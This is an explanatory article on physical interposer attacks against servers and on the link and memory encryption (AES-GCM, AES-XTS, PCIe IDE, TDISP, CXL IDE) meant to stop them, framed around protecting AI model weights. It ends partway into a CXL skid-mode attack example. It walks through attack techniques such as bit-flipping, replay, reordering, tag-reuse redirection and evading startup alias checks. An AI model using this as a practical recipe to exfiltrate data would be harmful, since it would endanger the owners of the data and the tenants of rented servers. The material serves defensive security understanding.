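# Link and memory encryption as a defense against physical interposers

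## What is an interposer, and what must encryption do to stop one?

An interposer is a device inserted between two electronic components to observe or alter the signals between them. Engineers use interposers to debug hardware. For example, a team developing an expansion card may put a bus analyzer between the card and the motherboard and record the traffic to find out why a transfer fails. An attacker can use the same kind of device to copy data out of a running computer without breaking into its software. Passwords and access permissions do not prevent this, because only the processor and its software enforce them, and the interposer picks up the signals after they have left the processor.

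Hardware designers defend against interposers by encrypting data inside the chips, so that only ciphertext reaches the wires. Link encryption covers data moving between chips, for example from a server's main processor to a graphics processor (GPU). Memory encryption covers data a processor keeps in separate memory chips.

Interposers are a particular concern for AI developers because a trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has most of what the developer paid for. NVIDIA, whose GPUs run many of these models, considers them highly valuable intellectual property. Yet their owners often run them on machines that another company houses and repairs. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, lists data center maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as two ways attackers could reach a server's motherboard. In 2025, its researchers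 and colleagues at the University of Birmingham presented a working memory interposer that cost less than 50 euros.

### The path of the weights through a server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server for training and running AI models, has two Intel Xeon processors, 2 TB of system memory and eight B300 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit in the system memory, but would need the memory of at least four GPUs.

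The weights arrive encrypted from a disk or over the network, and software on one of the Xeons decrypts them. They are plain data inside the processor's package, the sealed housing around the silicon. The processor can hold far less than a terabyte on board, so it immediately sends nearly all of the model to system memory, and the weights leave a package for the first time.

System memory sits on DIMMs, small circuit boards that plug into sockets on the motherboard. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) lists 32 DIMMs in a comparable server. Wires run from the processor to the socket and then across the DIMM to its memory chips, on some modules through extra buffer chips. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for memory protection with lower overhead, treats all of these wires as open to attack, including the ones on the DIMM itself.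 It excludes only the insides of the chip packages. Attacking those takes much more skill than attacking a socket, because an attacker would have to strip away layers of transistors and tap circuits at micron or nanometer scale while the chip kept running.

The weights go from system memory to the GPUs over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a processor and its expansion devices. A full-width PCIe link has 16 lanes of four wires each and carries data in packets. In a machine that shields its tenants from the operator, the GPU cannot read the tenant's memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual workaround, in which software on the processor encrypts the weights under a key it shares with the GPU and places the result in a bounce buffer, a stretch of memory open to other parts of the machine. The GPU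 fetches the ciphertext from there and decrypts it. The weights may therefore cross the memory bus more than once, under different encryption, before they reach PCIe. A newer arrangement encrypts in the PCIe hardware and doesn't need the bounce buffer. The link may also include switches, which route packets, and retimers, small chips that clean up a weakened signal and send it on.

The weights are harder to reach once they are inside the GPU's package. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has its processor chip and high-bandwidth memory in a single package, so there is no external wire between them where an attacker could insert an interposer.

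Data also leaves the GPU package when GPUs work together. Each GPU computes with its own share of the model and passes intermediate results to the others over NVLink, NVIDIA's GPU-to-GPU connection, which Supermicro rates at 1.8 TB per second. The traffic leaves one package and passes through separate switch chips to reach another. Much of it is computed from users' prompts, which may be as sensitive as the model, and software can also copy weights between GPUs over NVLink.

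The server also has slow connections for management alongside these fast ones. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer with its own network port that monitors and administers the server; in the DGX B300 it sits on a replaceable module. It reaches other components over wires such as the System Management Bus (SMBus). A standard PCIe slot has contacts for SMBus, and for the debugging interface JTAG, next to its data lanes. Nertney and Mandakolathur list firmware updates and power control among the BMC's functions, so an attacker would use these wires to change how a component behaves. The model's weights don't need to travel over them, so an attacker would look for those elsewhere.

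### Recording and interfering

A passive interposer copies the signals and lets them through unchanged. PCIe bus analyzers do this, and Nertney and Mandakolathur note that they are common throughout the industry. For memory, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an interposer under a DIMM that feeds a signal analyzer. The processor in that attack encrypted its data, but the addresses on the bus stayed readable, and their sequence revealed which parts of memory the victim program used and when. Encrypting the data does not prevent this kind of leak. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues set it aside as a separate problem, and it remains unsolved in much of what follows.

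An active interposer changes what arrives at the other end. It can alter, drop, forge, or reorder messages, or save a copy of one and send it again later, which is called a replay. *Why IDE Security Technology for PCIe and CXL?* (Ying, 2021), a blog post for the chip-design software company Cadence, suggests that a rogue retimer could do this. Finding a retimer in the path wouldn't raise suspicion, because retimers belong there.

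An interposer can do damage by reordering packets, without altering, forging or decrypting any of them. Programs often write a block of data and then set a flag to show that the data is ready. If the interposer delivers the flag before the data, the receiver reads the block's old contents.

An active interposer on a memory bus can also redirect reads and writes by changing the address signals, so that they reach a different cell from the one the processor requested. The KU Leuven board is an interposer of this kind. It manipulates signals between processor and memory without needing to decrypt the data, which shows how little equipment interference can take. Replay can be even simpler. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues describe an attacker who pulls out a DIMM, relies on the memory chips to hold their contents for a while without power, and later plugs the DIMM back in with its old contents.

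### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

One short message can show the difference between the three things that encryption has to provide. On Monday a processor stores the setting `allow=1` in memory, which lets an outside account download the weights. On Tuesday the owner withdraws the permission, and the processor overwrites the setting with `allow=0`. An attacker with an interposer on the memory bus wants the account to keep its access.

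*Confidentiality* means that the attacker cannot read the message. Encryption provides it, but the attacker may not need to read anything. Many encryption schemes combine each bit of data with one bit of a secret keystream, so flipping a bit in the ciphertext flips the same bit in the decrypted data. The characters 0 and 1 differ by a single bit in ASCII. An attacker who can guess the format can flip that bit in Tuesday's ciphertext, and the processor will decrypt it to `allow=1`. Nertney and Mandakolathur call a predictable outcome from such tampering highly improbable and worry about silent errors instead. That is too optimistic for encryption that uses a keystream, as their own example, AES-GCM, does.

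*Integrity* means that the receiver detects any change to the data. The usual tool is a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that only a holder of the secret key can compute. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues take as typical an 8-byte MAC for each 64 bytes of memory, and write it as

MAC = H<sub>k</sub>(data, address)

where H is the checksum function and k the key. An attacker without k can only guess, with one chance in 2<sup>64</sup> if the MAC is a good one. The flipped bit now causes an error. Because the address goes into the calculation, a valid pair of data and MAC from elsewhere in memory fails too.

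But the attacker recorded Monday's ciphertext and its MAC. After Tuesday's write, the interposer puts that pair back at the same address. The MAC formula covers only the data and the address, and both are the same as on Monday, so the check passes and the account has its permission back. The attacker can also do this without a recording if the interposer sends Tuesday's write to another cell, which leaves Monday's pair in place.

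*Freshness* means that data read is the latest version written, and the check needs an ingredient that changes over time. On a link, both chips can count the messages and put the count C<sub>t</sub> into the MAC:

MAC<sub>t</sub> = H<sub>k</sub>(data, C<sub>t</sub>)

If Monday's message was number 7 and the receiver has reached 8, replaying Monday's message fails because the receiver calculates with 8. Replay is harder to prevent in memory because an ordinary DIMM stores and returns data without keeping a count. The processor would have to track the version of every 64-byte line itself, and a server with 2 TB of memory has more than 30 billion of them.

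Synopsys' *Protecting Data over PCIe & CXL in Cloud Computing*, a product page from a supplier of chip designs, names observation, tampering, deletion, insertion and replay as the dangers to data on the wire. (CXL, or Compute Express Link, is a relative of PCIe that also attaches memory.) Set against the three properties, and with redirection and reordering added, the possible actions look like this:

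| What the interposer does | What happens at the receiver | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Nothing unusual | Encryption, which makes the recording unreadable |
| Alters or inserts data | Wrong data arrives | A MAC |
| Drops a message on a link | Data is missing | A message count, once the next message arrives |
| Reorders or replays messages on a link | Genuine data arrives at the wrong time | A message count |
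| Redirects a memory read | Data from another address arrives | A MAC that covers the address |
| Redirects or drops a memory write | The old data stays and passes its MAC check | Only a freshness check |
| Replays memory contents | Old data passes its MAC check | Only a freshness check |

### Two ways to use the same cipher

Link and memory encryption both build on AES, a standard cipher that uses a secret key to turn one 16-byte block into another. On its own, AES always gives the same output for the same input and key. Designers therefore use it within a larger scheme called a mode, and the choice of mode determines most of the entries in the table above.

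PCIe encryption uses AES-GCM. The sender feeds AES a number that changes with every message, called the initialization vector (IV), to get a keystream S. It combines S with the plaintext P bit by bit, using exclusive-or (⊕), to get the ciphertext C = P ⊕ S. It also computes a MAC, usually called a tag in GCM. NVIDIA's GPUs use 256-bit keys and 96-bit IVs for their traffic with the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver ignores any IV sent with a message and uses its own, which it advances after each decryption. The IV therefore also serves as the message count, and a replayed message fails because the receiver uses the wrong IV to decrypt it.

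The mode has one strict condition. If a sender ever uses the same key and IV twice, the keystream repeats, and

C<sub>1</sub> ⊕ C<sub>2</sub> = P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ P<sub>2</sub>

so an eavesdropper who knows one message can work out the other. NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the supply of IVs runs out.

Large-scale memory encryption at Intel and AMD uses AES-XTS or a close relative. Here the memory address takes the place of the counter. The memory controller derives a value T from the address and computes

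C = E<sub>k</sub>(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E<sub>k</sub> is AES under the key k. The attraction is cost: as Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out, the processor has no counters to store and none to fetch. AES-XTS by itself also has no MAC. A flipped ciphertext bit scrambles the whole 16-byte block into noise, which spoils the neat trick with `allow=0`, but the processor accepts the noise without an error. Some processors add a separate MAC. And because nothing in the formula changes over time, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, a repetition that Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges researchers have used to match ciphertext to plaintext with a passive interposer.

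### Where the keys come from

None of this helps if the machine's operator can look up the keys. Processor makers therefore build in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the operator should not be able to read or alter. In current servers, a TEE commonly holds an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) places AMD's trust boundary at the edge of the processor package, trusting the cores, caches and memory controller inside it and treating the memory, the memory bus and all PCIe devices as untrusted.

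Keys are easy to manage in memory encryption because the same chip encrypts and decrypts. In AMD's design, a small security processor on the chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controller over an internal connection, so the key never has to leave the package.

The chips at the two ends of a link must agree on a key over the same wires that the interposer may be tapping. Many devices do this with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry association DMTF that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted in March 2026. In DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, one side requests the other's certificates, which lead back to an authority it already trusts. It then sends a unique challenge, which the other side signs with a private key. In the H100, NVIDIA burns this key into fuses on each chip. The two sides then exchange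 values from which both can calculate a shared session key.

NVIDIA uses the Diffie–Hellman method for this last step. A passive interposer can record both values that cross the wire, but it cannot calculate the key from them in any practical amount of time. An active interposer could substitute its own values to set up a separate key with each side, but it would have to sign those values as the genuine GPU, which it cannot do without the GPU's private key. The exchange therefore withstands both kinds of interposer, as long as the virtual machine checks the certificates and signatures.

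### Why attestation does not reveal an interposer

Hardware uses the same signing keys for attestation, a signed statement of its identity, firmware and configuration. A customer renting a server asks for this statement before sending the server any secrets. AMD's processors sign a digest of the virtual machine's initial contents. NVIDIA's GPUs sign a report on their firmware and settings, and programs may run on the GPU only after the report has been verified.

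A passive interposer on the PCIe link does not make GPU attestation fail. The virtual machine sends a challenge, which the interposer records and passes on. The GPU is genuine and runs the right firmware, so it returns a valid signature, which the interposer also records. The virtual machine checks the signature, and the attestation passes. This is the correct result because everything in the signed statement is true, but the statement covers only the GPU and not the link.

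Checking attestation reports more carefully would not reveal a wire tap, because DMTF defines a measurement as a representation of firmware, software or configuration data on an endpoint, and a wire tap is not an endpoint. It has no certificate and runs no firmware that takes part in the exchange. An earlier version of DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, 1.3.2, describes a physical component as a device "contained in a single package", which is also roughly the limit of what an attester can report on. A genuine GPU with an analyzer clipped to its connector would therefore pass attestation, although a counterfeit GPU would fail.

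An active interposer can pass too, provided that it does not interfere while the test is running. AMD has tried to narrow this gap for memory aliasing, in which two addresses that the processor treats as different reach the same memory cell. Asad and colleagues report that current AMD firmware checks for aliases when the machine starts and records in the attestation that the check took place. This check, unlike the rest of the attestation, depends on something outside the package, but it runs only at startup. The KU Leuven and Birmingham researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) fitted their interposer with a switch, so that it begins to redirect addresses only when someone flips the switch, long after the machine has started. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a study of attacks on AMD's security processor, likewise records that a low-cost interposer for DDR4 memory, the generation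 before the current DDR5, evaded alias detection at startup. Asad and colleagues therefore treat bus interposition as outside SEV-SNP's guarantees and rely on whoever houses the server not to attempt it.

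## How do PCIe encryption and TDISP protect the link to a device?

PCIe has its own encryption standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, first published it as an addition to PCIe 5.0 and later made it part of version 6.0. *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems* (Manocha, 2025) lists purpose-built interposers, along with malicious switches and retimers, among the threats IDE is meant to counter.

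IDE protects packets between two ports, such as one on the processor and one on a GPU. Whoever runs the server still controls the GPU's settings, and those settings affect which software can reach the data on the GPU. A second standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), locks the settings and lets a confidential virtual machine inspect them before sending the device any data.

### Setting up the keys

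Each end of the link has a trusted component that handles the setup. On the processor it is the TEE security manager (TSM), and in the device it is the device security manager (DSM). Messages between them pass through the hypervisor, the software that runs the server's virtual machines. The hypervisor belongs to the operator, so neither component trusts it. Intel (2023), in a guide for companies that build such devices, sets out the steps:

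1. The TSM and the DSM open an SPDM session and agree on session keys. The TSM also collects the device's certificates and firmware measurements, which a virtual machine will check later. The hypervisor delivers the messages through a mailbox on the device, but once the session is open it handles only ciphertext.
2. The TSM sends the link keys to the device through this session and loads the matching keys into the processor's PCIe port, known as the root port. Each direction needs three keys, one for each kind of packet, so a single connection uses six.
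3. The TSM activates the keys, first for the receivers at both ends and then for the transmitters. In the opposite order, a port could send packets that the other port was not yet ready to decrypt.
4. Software switches IDE on, first in the device and then in the processor. The connection, which the standard calls a stream, moves from an insecure to a secure state, and the hardware encrypts the packets from then on.

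The SPDM session stays open for management messages, and closing it makes the stream insecure again. The TSM can replace the link keys without interrupting traffic. One bit in each packet's prefix shows which of two key sets the sender used, so the sender can switch to the new set between packets.

The root port holds the same keys as the device and needs as much protection. *ACAI* (2023), a research design that lets confidential virtual machines on Arm processors use accelerators, allows only trusted software to access the root port and its configuration. It also assumes that the processor's attestation covers the root port. A customer could then learn from the attestation that the link is encrypted, but not whether anyone has tapped it.

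### What happens to a packet

PCIe traffic consists of three kinds of packets: posted requests, such as memory writes, which get no reply; non-posted requests, such as memory reads, which get a reply; and completions, which are those replies. IDE treats the three kinds as separate sub-streams, each with its own key and counter.

The sender encrypts the data in each packet with AES-GCM and computes a MAC over the data and the header, which contains the packet's type, length and address. The header stays readable. A patch on Patchwork adds IDE support to a Linux tool that lists PCIe devices. It has an entry for only one algorithm, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys and a 96-bit MAC. The MAC adds 12 bytes to a packet. To save space, up to eight packets can share one MAC, which arrives with the last of them.

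In *Securing platform link with encryption*, a patent on PCIe encryption, the IV for each packet comes from a counter. In Manocha's layout, a protected packet has a prefix, a header, data and a MAC, but no counter field. Each port therefore has to keep its own count and advance it with every packet, and an interposer has no counter field to tamper with.

These counts keep packets in order within a sub-stream, but reads and writes have separate counts, so the receiver cannot use them to tell whether a read has overtaken a write. A read that arrives too early can return old data, so IDE uses another number to detect this. *Secure Stream Protocol For Serial Interconnect*, a patent application for a scheme of this type, describes this number as the number of posted requests sent since the last non-posted request or completion. A read can carry this number, and the receiver compares it with the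 number of writes that have arrived.

### An attack on three packets

Suppose an interposer sits between a processor and a GPU, and the processor sends the GPU three packets. Write A puts 256 bytes of model weights into the GPU's memory. Write B sets a flag to show the weights are ready. Read C requests the GPU's status. The count for writes is at 100, so the processor encrypts A with 100 and B with 101. C has a separate count, but it also carries the number 2, for the two writes before it.

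If the interposer only records traffic, it captures A's header, which shows that the processor wrote 256 bytes to a certain address. It captures the weights only as ciphertext. The GPU doesn't detect the recording because the interposer hasn't changed anything.

If the interposer flips a bit in the encrypted weights, the MAC no longer matches, and the GPU rejects the packet. The check also fails if the interposer changes the address in the header to send the weights somewhere else. A randomly guessed MAC has one chance in 2<sup>96</sup> of passing, and the attacker cannot keep guessing because the first failure takes the stream out of its secure state.

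If the interposer replays packet A by sending it again after B has arrived, the GPU checks it with its current count, 102. The check fails because the processor computed A's MAC with 100.

Next, the interposer drops A. B is now the first write to arrive, so the GPU checks it with 100 instead of 101, and the check fails. If the interposer also drops B, the GPU can detect the loss from C, which carries the number 2 although the GPU has counted no writes. If the interposer drops C as well, the GPU has nothing to check. The processor gets no reply and eventually times out, as it would with a broken cable. PCIe's lower layers number the packets and resend any that go missing, so the interposer has to forge those numbers and acknowledgements to drop a packet, but this requires no secret key.

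The last attack is reordering. Delivering B before A fails because the GPU checks the first write it receives with 100. Delivering C before B passes both count checks because C has its own count. The GPU detects this from the number 2, since only one write has arrived. Intel lists this kind of mismatch, where the receiver's count would fall below zero, as a failed check.

None of these checks involves a clock, so the GPU will accept all three packets even if an interposer holds them back and then delivers them in the right order. The weaknesses researchers found in 2025 depend partly on delays like this.

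When a check fails, Intel requires the device to stop working immediately rather than send an alarm, which an interposer could block or delay. Software that then reads the device's registers will usually get all ones, and it can confirm that something is wrong by asking for the device's state over the SPDM session. An attacker can therefore always shut down the link. The standards do not require protection against such denial of service, and encryption could not provide it, because anyone who can insert an interposer can also cut a wire.

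### Link streams and selective streams

The three packets above travelled directly from the processor to the GPU. Many servers have switches between the two, and the type of stream determines whether a switch can read the data.

A link stream protects all the packets between two neighboring ports. If there is a switch on the way, it decrypts each packet, and a second link stream can encrypt it again for the next link. An interposer on either link then gets only ciphertext, but a malicious or compromised switch could copy the data while it is unencrypted. Retimers don't need the keys because they don't process packets, so a link stream passes through them still encrypted.

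A selective stream runs end to end, so switches forward its packets without decrypting them and need no keys. It covers only certain packets, which the port selects by their address or the ID of the destination device. According to Cadence, a port can have up to 8 link streams and 256 selective streams, and engineers can combine the two types. TDISP requires devices to support selective streams, which suits a rented server, where the customer has no reason to trust a switch that the operator installed.

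Choosing packets this way can leave some of them unencrypted. Under the rules Intel summarizes, a port first looks for a selective stream that matches the packet's address or destination. If it finds none, it uses the default selective stream, and failing that, the link stream. If software has set up none of these, the packet goes out unencrypted. Protection on the wire therefore depends on the ports' settings, which someone has to check.

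GPUs also exchange data with other devices, such as network cards. The standards allow a direct stream between two devices, but Intel's 2023 design for its own processors does not support one. In that design, the first device sends the data to the processor, which decrypts it inside its package and encrypts it again for the second device.

### What an interposer can still see

Packet headers leak the most information. A switch has to read the address in the header to forward a packet, so IDE authenticates the header but doesn't encrypt it. An interposer can therefore see which addresses a program uses, in what order, and how much data it moves each time. A 2019 memory-bus attack used addresses in much the same way to infer its victim's behavior.

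PCIe 6.0 has an optional remedy, partial header encryption, which hides some of the address if both ends support it. The code on Patchwork lists four levels. The lowest hides 16 bits, which conceals where in a 256-kilobyte block the data is going, and the highest hides 40 bits, which conceals the position within four terabytes. The remaining bits stay visible so that switches can forward packets by address. Harriman's patent *Stream Routing and IDE Enhancements for PCIe* proposes that switches forward packets by stream number instead, so that the sender could encrypt more of the header.

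IDE does not cover every packet. Selective streams leave out some device configuration requests, as well as reads and writes to the old I/O address space. Intel notes that the standards don't require configuration requests to be secure, which is one reason TDISP locks the configuration instead.

IDE does not protect link-control traffic either. The two chips constantly exchange short messages to acknowledge packets and report how much buffer space they have left. These messages belong to a PCIe layer below the one IDE protects, so an interposer can read and forge them. They contain no customer data, but forging them can stall the link.

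An interposer can also measure the timing and volume of traffic, including when a GPU receives work and how long it takes to return results. The total amount of data sent to the GPUs when a model loads would reveal the model's approximate size.

### What TDISP adds

A valid MAC shows that a packet came from the right port, but not which software caused it. The hypervisor runs on the same processor as the confidential virtual machine. If it tries to read the GPU's memory, the root port may encrypt its request with the same key, and the MAC will be valid. IDE therefore uses a T bit in the packet's prefix to mark packets that come from inside a TEE. An interposer cannot set this bit without invalidating the MAC.

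TDISP builds its rules on the T bit. It applies them to a device interface, which may be a whole device or only the share of it that the operator has assigned to one virtual machine. The interface is always in one of four states:

| State | What happens | Who can reach the interface's protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The hypervisor sets up the interface | It has no protected memory yet |
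| CONFIG_LOCKED | The virtual machine inspects the fixed settings | Nobody |
| RUN | The virtual machine uses the interface | Senders of packets with the T bit, on the right stream |
| ERROR | The interface has stopped after a fault or a forbidden change | Nobody |

The hypervisor first configures the interface and assigns it memory addresses. It then has the TSM send a lock command, and the device discards any leftover requests. Next, the virtual machine checks the certificates and firmware measurements that the TSM collected. It might require a certificate from an authority it trusts and firmware that matches the manufacturer's latest published values.

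The virtual machine also reads a report on the interface, which lists the memory ranges that belong to it and states whether the device will allow firmware updates while in use. If these checks pass, the virtual machine accepts the ranges and has the TSM start the interface. If not, it rejects the device and sends it no data. The interface has to be locked before the inspection because the hypervisor could otherwise present harmless settings and change them as soon as the virtual machine had approved them.

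After that, the device moves the interface to ERROR if the hypervisor writes to a locked configuration register or resets the interface. It does the same if the interface's IDE stream becomes insecure, so an interposer's tampering that causes a MAC check to fail also shuts off access to the data in the device. To use the interface again, the hypervisor has to return it to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, and the device erases the virtual machine's data during that transition.

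TDISP also guards against a form of aliasing that could arise if a device handled shorter addresses than the processor. Intel therefore requires devices to support addresses at least as long as the processor's.

A virtual machine that accepts an interface then has to trust the DSM of the whole device, even if it uses only a small share of the device. TDISP also requires the device to keep the virtual machine's data confidential in its own memory, but makes integrity protection optional. A lack of integrity protection matters little for a GPU with its memory in the same package. On a device with separate memory chips, an interposer behind the PCIe port might have access to encrypted data that has no MAC.

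Intel calls its implementation TDX Connect, and AMD calls its own SEV-TIO. AMD says the technology improves speed as well as security. Once a virtual machine trusts a device, the two can work directly in the machine's private memory, without a bounce buffer. Intel built support into its Xeon 6 processors before devices and operating systems were ready. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, dates Linux's initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication to version 6.19, in February 2026. According to the notes for that change, in the *History log of /linux/drivers/pci/ide.c*, the full TDISP procedure is left for a later phase, but encryption is useful in the meantime because it may stop interposers from capturing plain PCIe traffic. A server at that stage would have link encryption, but its virtual machines could not yet lock and approve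 a device.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2025

On December 9, 2025, PCI-SIG disclosed three weaknesses in IDE that four Intel employees had found. The flaws are in the specification, so a manufacturer could follow it and still build a vulnerable product. In all three cases, the receiver accepts genuine packets at the wrong time or in the wrong place, so the attacker does not need to break AES or learn a key.

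The first vulnerability is called Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612) (The Hacker News, 2025). A receiving port is missing an integrity check, so an attacker can reorder packets and the receiver may process stale data. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) traces this to insufficient guidance on packet order and on the uniqueness of tags, the numbers that match a reply to its request. The counts in the example above were meant to prevent forbidden reordering but evidently did not cover every case.

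Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613) exploits tag reuse. Suppose the processor reads from a device with tag 5, and an interposer holds back the reply. The processor times out and frees the tag. When it later uses tag 5 for a different read, the interposer releases the old reply. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) describes how the receiver can then accept the old data as the answer to the new request. The MAC is valid because the device did send this reply. To keep the count correct, the interposer would also have to hold back any later replies in the same sub-stream. If the two reads came from different virtual machines, one could receive the other's data.

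In the third case, Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614), an interposer holds back one customer's write while the operator reassigns the device to another customer's virtual machine. IDE keys belong to a stream, which several interfaces on the device can share, so reassigning the device does not automatically change the keys. If nobody replaces the keys or clears the packets still in transit, the interposer can release the old write after the new customer has started work, and the receiver will process it as part of the new customer's traffic.

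AMD and Intel both rate the weaknesses at 1.8 out of 10, or low. Intel (2025) assumes a highly complex attack by someone with privileged access to the system's software, and the scoring method lowers the rating for both conditions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 6.5, or medium, for the weakness with the reused tags. The low scores are reasonable for a company that runs its own servers and trusts its staff, but less reassuring for a customer who uses IDE precisely because the operator has privileged software and physical access.

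PCI-SIG's remedy is IDE TLP (transaction layer packet) Reordering Enhancement, a draft change to the standard. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), PCI-SIG planned to include it in PCIe 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 systems. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, advises customers to install firmware updates from their suppliers. Operating systems and applications may not be able to detect the attacks, because IDE works below them in the hardware. For the delayed writes, Intel also recommends the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected with version 2.1 of its TDX software.

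CERT/CC listed Intel and AMD as affected, and AMD said its EPYC 9005 processors may be vulnerable. NVIDIA and Dell were among four companies listed as not affected. The status of the other 19 organizations on the list, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, was unknown at the time of the disclosure.

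## How does CXL encryption work, and what can slip through before the check?

Compute Express Link (CXL) connects processors to memory and accelerators over the same kind of wiring as PCIe. According to *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect*, all major processor makers have adopted it. Programs can read and write CXL memory with the same instructions they use for a DIMM, so a server can have more memory than its DIMM sockets hold. SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, gives proprietary model parameters as an example of what a CXL memory device could store. Model weights might therefore pass through an interposer on a CXL link.

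Three protocols share the CXL link. CXL.io works like PCIe and handles setup. CXL.mem lets the processor use the device's memory, and CXL.cache lets an accelerator keep copies of data from the processor's memory. CXL.mem and CXL.cache move data in 64-byte lines and have to be fast, so they use small, fixed-size units called flits. A 68-byte CXL 2.0 flit has four 16-byte slots for requests and data, a 2-byte checksum (CRC) that detects transmission errors, and 2 bytes that identify its protocol.

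### Encrypting the flits

CXL has had IDE since version 2.0. CXL.io follows the PCIe rules, with the same readable headers, and presumably shares the weaknesses that PCI-SIG disclosed in December 2025. Cache and memory traffic has a separate design, which Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman (2021) explain in *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, a presentation for the CXL Consortium, the group behind the standard. They include interposers among the threats but, as with PCIe, exclude denial of service.

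CXL encryption handles key exchange and AES-GCM counters much as PCIe does, but it hides more. Only 32 bits of a flit's header stay readable. The rest of the flit is encrypted, including the addresses in read and write requests. An interposer therefore can't see which lines of memory a program uses, although it could on a PCIe link or under a DIMM. It can still measure the timing and volume of traffic.

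Reordering is also harder because all cache and memory flits in one direction share a key and a counter, and each MAC covers a run of consecutive flits. If an interposer moves a read ahead of a write, the MAC check fails, so CXL doesn't need the extra count that PCIe uses to compare reads with writes.

The CRC has no key, and the receiver checks it before decrypting anything. If a flit fails the CRC, the receiver requests it again, and the IDE hardware never processes the damaged copy. *Enhancing Security in CXL* (Arora, 2025) describes a test that injects random CRC errors, after which the link should recover and stay in its secure state. An interposer can therefore slow the link down with deliberate errors without causing a MAC failure. It can also alter a flit and calculate a matching CRC, and then only the MAC will reveal the change.

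Encryption also hinders legitimate test equipment. Analyzers for CXL links already exist, according to a presentation from PNNL, a US national laboratory, but they need the keys to display encrypted traffic. Makaram and Harriman, in *Questions from the “Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption” Webinar*, mention work on a standard way to supply either the real keys or keys reserved for debugging. If a manufacturer left such a feature open on a working server, an attacker's interposer could use it too.

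IDE is optional, and software turns it on separately for CXL.io and for cache and memory traffic. So a customer who knows that CXL.io is encrypted can't conclude that the memory traffic is too. A memory device that serves several servers can also use IDE on some of its links and not on others.

### Why switches have to be trusted

A PCIe switch can forward a packet in a selective stream without decrypting it. CXL has no selective streams for cache and memory traffic, because one MAC covers many flits that may be going to different devices. If a switch sent them to different places, no device would have all the flits it needed to check the MAC. Giving each flit its own MAC would avoid the problem, but Makaram and Harriman reject this because a MAC takes up one of a flit's four slots, so a quarter of the link's bandwidth would go to MACs.

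CXL encrypts each link separately, like a PCIe link stream, with different keys on each side of a switch, so anyone who controls the switch can read the data and the addresses. PNNL's presentation warns that switches will probably have built-in features for capturing data, which a malicious operator could use.

In the presentation *CXL Confidential Computing*, Google engineer Glisse objects to having to trust every chip along the path. The objection is serious for a rented server, where the operator chooses the switches, but it doesn't apply to a memory device that plugs directly into the processor's own port. As on PCIe, retimers don't need the keys. CXL 4.0 allows up to four retimers on a link, according to Benavides and Wagh (2025) in *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0*. A rogue retimer could still alter the ciphertext, and the consequences depend on when the receiver checks the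 MAC.

### Containment mode and skid mode

In containment mode, the receiver holds each group of flits until the group's MAC arrives and passes the check. The processor or device never acts on altered data, but it has to wait. The groups are small to keep the wait short, and the sender can close a group early if traffic pauses.

In skid mode, the receiver decrypts and releases each flit immediately, then checks the MAC once the MAC arrives. This adds almost no delay, and because flits don't wait for the check, each MAC can cover a much larger group of them. In CXL 2.0, MACs take up one slot in 20 in containment mode (about 5% of the link's capacity) and one in 512 in skid mode (about 0.2%).

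CXL 3.x also has 256-byte flits, of which about 240 bytes are content. ShuWang (2025), in *The Evolution of CXL.CacheMem IDE*, gives the group sizes for these larger flits:

| Flit type | Containment mode | Skid mode |
|---|---|---|
| 68 bytes (CXL 2.0), 64 bytes of content | 5 flits, 320 bytes per MAC | 128 flits, 8,192 bytes per MAC |
| 256 bytes (CXL 3.x), about 240 bytes of content | 2 flits, 480 bytes per MAC | 32 flits, 7,680 bytes per MAC |

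A receiver in skid mode can release slightly more than one group of data before the check. In CXL 2.0, the MAC may arrive as late as the sixth flit after the group ends. By then, the receiver may have released all 128 flits of the group and five from the next one, or 8,512 bytes. A full-width CXL 2.0 link running at full speed carries 133 flits in about 140 nanoseconds, during which a 3 GHz processor completes more than 400 clock cycles.

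The deadline is measured in flits rather than time, so an interposer that stalled the link before the MAC arrived might be able to keep the window open until some other timeout ended the connection.

### An attack inside the skid window

Suppose the permission setting from the first section, now `allow=0`, is in CXL memory, and the link runs in skid mode. An outside account requests the weights, so the program reads the setting. The device sends the line containing the setting in the first flit of a new group.

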